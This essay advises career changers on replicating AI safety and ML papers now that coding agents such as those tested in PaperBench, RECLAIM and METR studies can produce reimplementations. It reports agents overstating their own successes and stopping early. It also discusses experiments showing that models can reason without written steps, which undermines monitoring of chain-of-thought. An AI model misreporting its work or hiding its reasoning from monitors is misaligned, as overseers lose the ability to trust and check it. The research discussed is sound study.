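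Replicating a paper can also lead directly to work on shared code. BlueDot tells software engineers to start applying for safety jobs now and, while they apply, to replicate a safety paper so that they understand how researchers work. It also suggests fixing problems in the open-source tools those researchers use, such as Inspect, a framework for testing models, and TransformerLens, a library for studying their internals. Someone replicating a paper with these tools will soon run into their bugs and missing features. This also answers the objection that outsiders don't know what a library needs.

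One of BlueDot's suggestions is to add a benchmark to inspect-evals, Inspect's companion library of ready-to-run tests. The library's public list of open issues includes benchmarks its maintainers would like added. To add one, a learner has to read how the benchmark works, write new code for it and submit the code as a pull request. The learner practices reimplementing published work, and someone who knows the field reviews the result. For a competent programmer with no contacts in AI safety, that's probably a better first project than another private reimplementation of PPO.

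## What a reimplementation shows when AI can write the code

Another weakness of a private PPO reimplementation as a hiring signal is that coding agents can now produce one. These are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human help. An employer who opens a tidy PPO repository can't tell whether its owner spent two weeks on it or an afternoon. The same may be true for a recent research paper, depending on how well agents can replicate papers, which several groups have measured.

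### PaperBench

In April 2025, OpenAI published an early test, *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which asked AI agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. ICML, a major conference in the field, had selected the papers for special presentation in 2024. (One of the researchers was Jun Shern Chan, who had followed Ziegler's example in 2020.) The agents could browse the web but not use the original code. Each had to submit a repository with a script that reran all its experiments. The researchers ran the script on a fresh machine so that an agent couldn't get credit for copying the paper's numbers into its output.

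PaperBench grades each replication against a tree of requirements developed with one of the paper's authors. The trees for its 20 papers end in a total of 8,316 pass-or-fail items. Some check whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match. Each branch gets the weighted average of the scores below it. Suppose a paper's main method has a weight of 3 and a side experiment has a weight of 1. An agent that scores 50% on the method and 100% on the side experiment gets (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 62.5%, possibly without reproducing the main result. A score of 20% therefore doesn't mean the agent replicated one paper in five.

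The best agent in the main test used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, or 24.4% when the researchers stopped it from finishing early. They also recruited eight people who had or were working on a machine learning PhD. On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, against 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first but barely improved after the first hour, and the humans passed it after about a day. The humans could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, so their score included some help from AI.

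The agents' scores are now out of date, but the human result is still useful for planning. People with much more training than most career changers got less than half the marks in 48 hours, which is consistent with DeepMind's allowance of a few hundred hours for one paper.

Starace and colleagues also ran a cheaper version that graded only whether the code looked right, without running it, and o1 scored 43.4%. An employer who skims a repository is judging it in much the same way, and is just as likely to overrate the work.

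### What agents could do by late 2026

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Illinois, is the closest recent test to reimplementing a paper. It asked AI agents to reproduce one chosen result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. When a paper's code, data and trained model had been released, the best agent reproduced 41% of the results. When no code had been released and the agent had to write it, the best agent reproduced 15%.

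But Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. They tested three models with downloadable weights and one from Meta, so an applicant with access to a leading model can probably do better than 15%.

*PAPERBENCHX* (2026) did include leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The best of ten set-ups fully reproduced 14% of the 93 tasks and averaged 59% with partial credit. Most of the papers come from fields such as antenna design and chemistry, where the agent has to operate specialist simulation software, so these results are weak evidence of how well an agent would reproduce a typical machine learning paper.

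The most worrying result for someone hoping to stand out is in debugging, which took up most of Rahtz's eight months. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 41 bugs from its own research experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix, and the model scored 78%. The five tests OpenAI used to judge how well the model could speed up AI research don't include PaperBench.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, it had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The 27-hour figure is within the 20 to 40 hours per paper that Mukobi's guide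 implies.

The comparison is only rough. Mukobi's hours are for learners, and a skilled engineer would need fewer, which makes the agents look even stronger. But an agent with a 27-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, and METR chose tasks where success is easy to check. An agent reimplementing a paper that leaves out a crucial setting has no such clear target. METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

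Horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, they would pass 40 hours in early 2027 and reach 300 hours, roughly DeepMind's figure for a full reproduction, around the end of that year.

### Whether finished code still separates applicants

In 2018, anyone with a working reimplementation of a hard paper had almost certainly spent weeks debugging it. Now AI may have written the code for about $12, the average cost of an attempt in RECLAIM.

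An applicant can also try many papers and show only the successes. RECLAIM's best success rate for papers without code was 15%. At that rate, an agent working on ten such papers would have about an 80% chance of reproducing at least one (1 − 0.85¹⁰, if the attempts are independent). All ten attempts would cost around $120, much less than Rahtz spent on one paper.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran a 19-day public challenge to reproduce papers from ICML 2026. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, counted 1,221 participants, who used coding agents to produce 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. Even the instructions in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* are addressed to the coding agent, with none for the person using it. Participants averaged five or six logbooks each in under three weeks, about the number of papers Mukobi set for a whole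 level. Many logbooks covered much less than a full replication, and the challenge fully reproduced only 266 papers. Still, an employer can no longer be impressed by the number of papers on someone's GitHub page.

Mukobi had moved some way towards this view by 2024. He still suggested replicating papers for experience, but told learners to focus on the key results and not waste time on lots of experiments. He expected machine learning engineering skills to matter less as AI got better at writing code. His example was a friend who hadn't studied computer science but got into the MATS fellowship in 2023 with good ideas about AI risk. The friend had GPT-4 write most of the code and did very well. Mukobi thought understanding deep learning still helped in deciding which experiments to run.

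Reimplementing a paper still teaches as much as it did before AI could write the code, provided the learner does the work. Someone who writes PPO by hand, gets a bad result and traces it to a missing minimum in the objective learns much more than someone who asks an agent to fix the code. A sensible compromise is to write the core method yourself and leave the plotting and data loading to the agent. What you learn is a good reason to keep doing the exercise, but it doesn't make the repository any more convincing to an employer.

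Interviews can partly make up for that. An interviewer can ask why PPO takes a minimum and what would happen without it, or put a bug in the applicant's code and watch them look for it. Someone who did the work should find this fairly easy. Google DeepMind lets applicants use coding agents in interviews, and they also have to show that they can direct an agent well and notice when it's wrong. But this only helps applicants who get an interview, and a repository used to be a way to get noticed.

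The best reply is that checking the work is still hard. In RECLAIM, the most common mistake, made in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The agents also judged their own work badly, claiming 128 successes when the separate AI model that graded the runs confirmed 73. One agent claimed 43 and had 10, while the strongest claimed 19 and had 27. So an applicant who has AI make ten attempts may well have a success among them but not know which one it is.

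Agents also tend to give up early. The failed runs in RECLAIM used an average of 29% of their computing budget. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) ran PaperBench tasks on models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and used automatic messages to tell agents that they had plenty of time left and should carry on.

In the runs that succeeded without released code, the agents rebuilt one component and checked it against a figure in the paper before running the full experiment. This seems like a good habit for people too. A write-up that shows such checking is better evidence of skill than the code is. That may soon change, given GPT-6 Astra's debugging score. The managers MATS interviewed also expect AI to take over more technical work. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) already describes a way to make agents keep records and pass set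 checks before they can mark a result as matched.

### Testing safety papers

Another way to stand out is to replicate a paper when nobody knows whether its result holds. An employer might want to know whether a recent safety finding is real, but would learn nothing about PPO from one more working copy.

Many of these findings may need checking. One researcher complained on LessWrong that several well-received safety papers were hard to replicate. The researcher said that one popular paper was mostly false and that its good-looking statistics depended on a very specific evaluation set-up. The researcher estimated that a junior person could work out how solid a paper was in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small early-career team could check most of the important ones for about $200,000 a year. The post didn't name the papers, so readers couldn't check the accusation. An experienced researcher agreed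 that many safety papers don't replicate well, but added that many others replicate in part, and that whether this is a problem depends on what the papers claimed.

Work by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt is a good template for a small replication. Earlier experiments had found that language models struggled to combine two facts without writing out the steps, and that they got no benefit from filler tokens, which are meaningless text placed before the answer to give a model more room to compute. Greenblatt repeated both tests on recent models and found that filler tokens improved performance and that the models could combine two or even three facts. These results matter for safety because developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, which doesn't help if the model can work things out without writing anything down.

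Another researcher admired these experiments but thought they looked obvious in hindsight and needed no special machine learning expertise. In that researcher's view, an eager beginner trying to get into MATS would ideally have run them first. This may underrate Greenblatt's skill in choosing which old results to test, since a replication that only confirms expectations attracts much less attention.

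A useful variation can be even smaller. After researchers reported that training a model on insecure code could make it misbehave in unrelated ways, one reader replicated the result and then removed every training example containing "chmod 777", a command that lets anyone read or change a file. The model still misbehaved, which suggests that this one crude pattern in the data doesn't explain the whole finding. But the reader mentioned this only in a comment on Twitter, where few employers would see it.

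People who know the hiring process disagree about how much such work helps. One researcher who had been involved in hiring said they wouldn't have counted a replication as strong evidence of research skill. Another thought projects like Greenblatt's were really helpful for getting hired, especially if someone had done several. A third rated each of Greenblatt's posts slightly above the typical MATS project, but expected a strong fellow to finish two to five like them during the programme. They may have different kinds of work in mind, since repeating an old result is less impressive than finding that it no longer holds.

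*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* sets out a plan for a team that would do this work full time, starting with a summer fellowship. The team would write each paper's method from scratch, exactly as described, then look for weaknesses such as a badly built baseline or an effect that appears in only one model. It would choose papers by five criteria:

- how much the paper influences policy, company practice or the way people talk about AI safety
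- how much other important research depends on it
- how likely it seems to fail
- how much time and money a replication would take
- how recently it came out, since a check within weeks is the most useful

A beginner could use the same list but give more weight to cost. Even a minimal version of the bigger replications the team has in mind can cost thousands of dollars in computing alone. In its plan, the team also warns against hunting for bad papers, because anyone who sets out to find failures will find them. It expects most replications to turn up no more than two very minor problems.

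A reader of the plan objected that AI companies may already have checked the results that matter, since they will want to use any safety technique that works and will presumably test it first. The plan's author doubted that this happens much, and pointed out that people outside the companies can't learn from private checks anyway. Waiting for a company to find the flaw also takes up its safety researchers' time. The reply gives convincing reasons to publish replications, but the objection should still affect which results an applicant chooses to replicate. A company that has already tested a technique won't learn much from an outsider's small version, so a claim that people often cite but no company would build into a product may be a better choice.

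### When the result doesn't replicate

When a newcomer's replication fails, often nobody can tell whether the newcomer made a mistake. In 76 of RECLAIM's 400 runs, the agent followed the method and still missed the target, and Salunkhe and colleagues couldn't say whether the agent, the hardware or chance was the cause. In the Hugging Face challenge, independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and the organisers rechecked every claim that a result had been disproved. Experienced people fail too. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running effort that reproduced only 162 of 255 papers without using the original code.

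Rahtz's final settings worked one time in three. Someone who ran them three times would, by chance, see only failures about 30% of the time, since (2/3)³ is about 0.3, and might conclude that the method was broken. It takes eight runs to bring that risk below 5%.

A credible write-up of a failed replication therefore needs to include:

- the exact claim and number under test, and how close a result had to come to count as a match, both fixed before the first run
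- evidence that the code works, such as a simpler result from the same paper that it does reproduce
- the results of every run, including the number of random seeds
- every difference from the original in model, data or scale, and any place where the paper and its released code disagree
- what the replicator tried after the first failure, and what the original authors said about it
- the code and logs, with one command that reruns everything on a clean machine
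- which parts an AI agent wrote, and how the applicant checked them

The conclusion also has to match the evidence. If the cause is still unknown, the plan for the replication team recommends saying so and leaving the implications open. A safety team will probably trust that more than a confident claim that a published result is false, even if it may feel like a weak ending for a portfolio piece.

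Applicants can also ask for outside review. NeurIPS 2026 has an official track for reproducibility papers. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, a paper must first be accepted by the journal TMLR, which reviews submissions year-round. Few beginners will get that far with a first project, but those who do can show employers the reviews.
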